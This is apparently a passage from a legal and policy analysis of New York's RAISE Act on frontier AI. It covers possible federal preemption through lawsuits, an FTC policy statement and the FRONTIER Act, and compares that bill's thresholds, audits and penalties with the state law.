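The same review identifies only one state AI law that the Justice Department has challenged in court, Colorado's AI Act of 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also challenged it. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, and EPIC complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may thus weaken a state law without a court ruling, though the suits may not have been the main reason Colorado replaced its law.

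No federal suit against the RAISE Act appears to have been filed by early December 2026, and the review mentions none against SB 53, which has been in force since January. This may suggest that the task force is not prioritizing laws on catastrophic risk, but it is weak evidence about New York because the state has had nothing to enforce yet.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law. Even if the commission is right about Colorado, its theory applies poorly to New York, because the RAISE Act requires disclosure and doesn't regulate how a developer's model answers.

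### How strong a lawsuit would be

The Justice Department or a developer could argue that the Act burdens interstate commerce, since New York would be penalizing decisions made mostly in California. That argument looks hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though it mainly affected farms in other states. The RAISE Act treats New York companies no better than others, and section 1425 requires a link to the state.

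The argument that the Act compels speech is more serious. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that its view of whether a model might cause a catastrophe is also a matter of opinion. New York could answer that it asks for information about a product's safety and lets large developers choose their own policies. The ruling doesn't bind federal courts in New York. The framework and the risk summaries in transparency reports seem the most vulnerable to this argument. Confidential incident reports look much less vulnerable, since businesses have long had to report accidents to regulators.

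### The bills in Congress

Congress could override the Act much more reliably than the president could, but it has repeatedly failed to agree on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were trying again that November.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would almost certainly have covered the RAISE Act.

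The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the clause is aimed at.

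New York imposed its obligations before Congress acted, so the state could argue that they were not "new" and that the clause blocked only later laws. The sponsor's summary strongly suggests that the clause would also block existing laws, but a court would give more weight to the statute's wording.

Anyone who wants strict rules would find a good deal to like in the July bill apart from that clause.

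| | New York's final text | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years |
| Annual independent audit | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
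| Incident reports go to | DIGIT | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day for most duties |

A start-up with $300 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need a framework under the federal bill but not in New York. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the federal bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft had included whistleblower protections.

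On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version that could leave New York's law largely intact. According to Broadband Breakfast, it calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force and weaker ones would be overridden. Trahan had not yet published the full text, according to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service.

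The outcome would depend largely on whether courts compared the laws as a whole or duty by duty. A company with $600 million in revenue and $700 million in AI spending would need a framework in New York but would not be a large developer under the federal bill's July thresholds. New York's law is more protective as applied to that company, even though the federal bill is stricter for the biggest laboratories. Courts might therefore block the state's rule if they compared whole laws, but would probably uphold it if they compared each duty.

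The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still pending there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the House, so a law that blocks New York's rules without replacing them looks less likely than it did in June.

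### The argument over a patchwork

The argument for a federal law is that a developer trains one model for the whole country and shouldn't have to satisfy dozens of legislatures. A large state can in effect set national policy, because no developer will build a separate model for New York. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

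New York's best argument against preemption is that the final text mostly matches California's SB 53, so a developer can write one framework for both states. Under section 1422(8), the state is also willing to accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strong as its own. Congress has not yet written one. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

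The complaint about a patchwork of state laws will become stronger if DIGIT uses its rulemaking power to add requirements that no other state has. A national law would be better for developers, and probably for the public, if it were as strict as the July bill and a capable agency enforced it. Overriding state laws before such an agency exists would leave a period with no working rules.

### What a successful challenge would change

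The effect on the two offices depends on which part of the Act is invalidated. Section 4 of S. 8828 provides that if a court finds one part invalid, the rest remains in effect.

If a court struck down the framework and transparency report requirements as compelled speech, the Attorney General would lose the most, because the office could no longer seek RAISE Act penalties against developers that lack a framework or violate one. DIGIT would still register developers and receive incident reports and internal-use summaries. The summaries might contain less, though, because a developer without a binding framework would have less reason to carry out the assessments they describe.

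The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have nearly the opposite effect. DIGIT would probably lose both kinds of confidential report. It might keep registration, since a list of a company's owners isn't information about catastrophic risk, but the registry would have little purpose left. The Attorney General could opt in to receive federal reports and sue under the federal law, which has much higher penalties. A large developer that went 90 days without publishing a framework could owe up to $90 million under the federal law, compared with $1 million under New York's if a court counted the lapse as one violation.

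The Attorney General could still use New York's general laws against fraud and deceptive practices. The July bill preserves generally applicable laws, and a ruling against the RAISE Act's disclosure duties wouldn't allow a company to lie in a framework it chose to publish.

The Attorney General's office would defend the Act, because it represents the state and its agencies in court. A developer usually can't sue New York itself in federal court, so it would probably name Letitia James and the superintendent of financial services as defendants. The Justice Department could sue the state directly.

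A judge could block enforcement while the case continued. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), such an order should normally go no further than needed to protect the parties that sued. If one laboratory won such an order in early 2027, its competitors would still have to register with DIGIT and report incidents within 72 hours.
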